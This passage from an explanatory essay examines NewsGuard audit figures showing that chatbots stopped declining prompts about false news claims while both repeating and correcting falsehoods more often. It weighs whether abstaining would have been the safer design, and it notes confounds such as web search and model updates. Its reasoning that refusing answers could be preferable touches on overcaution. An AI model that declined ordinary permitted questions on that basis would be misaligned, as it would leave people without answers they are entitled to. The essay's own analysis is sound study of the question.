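NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests ten leading chatbots with prompts about false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that corrected it rose from 51% to 65%.

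The chatbots repeated falsehoods more often and also corrected them more often, so they became more useful to some people and more harmful to others. If their replies to the prompts they already answered stayed the same, 17 of the 31 new answers per 100 prompts were false. Declining those 31 prompts would then have been better for anyone who thinks repeating a falsehood does at least as much harm as a correction does good.

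However, NewsGuard used different false claims in the two years, and the companies updated their models in between. Many of the chatbots also gained web search, which NewsGuard considers a major cause of the change because it exposes them to unreliable sites. The increase therefore has at least two causes. The chatbots answered prompts they would once have declined, and some used worse sources.

Comparisons between products have the same weakness. Voss describes an October 2026 study by First Page Sage, a marketing firm, in which platforms that declined to answer more often hallucinated less overall. We would expect this if abstention prevents errors, but more careful companies may also build better search and choose better models. To find out how much abstention contributes, a tester would have to change how readily one product declines and nothing else about it.
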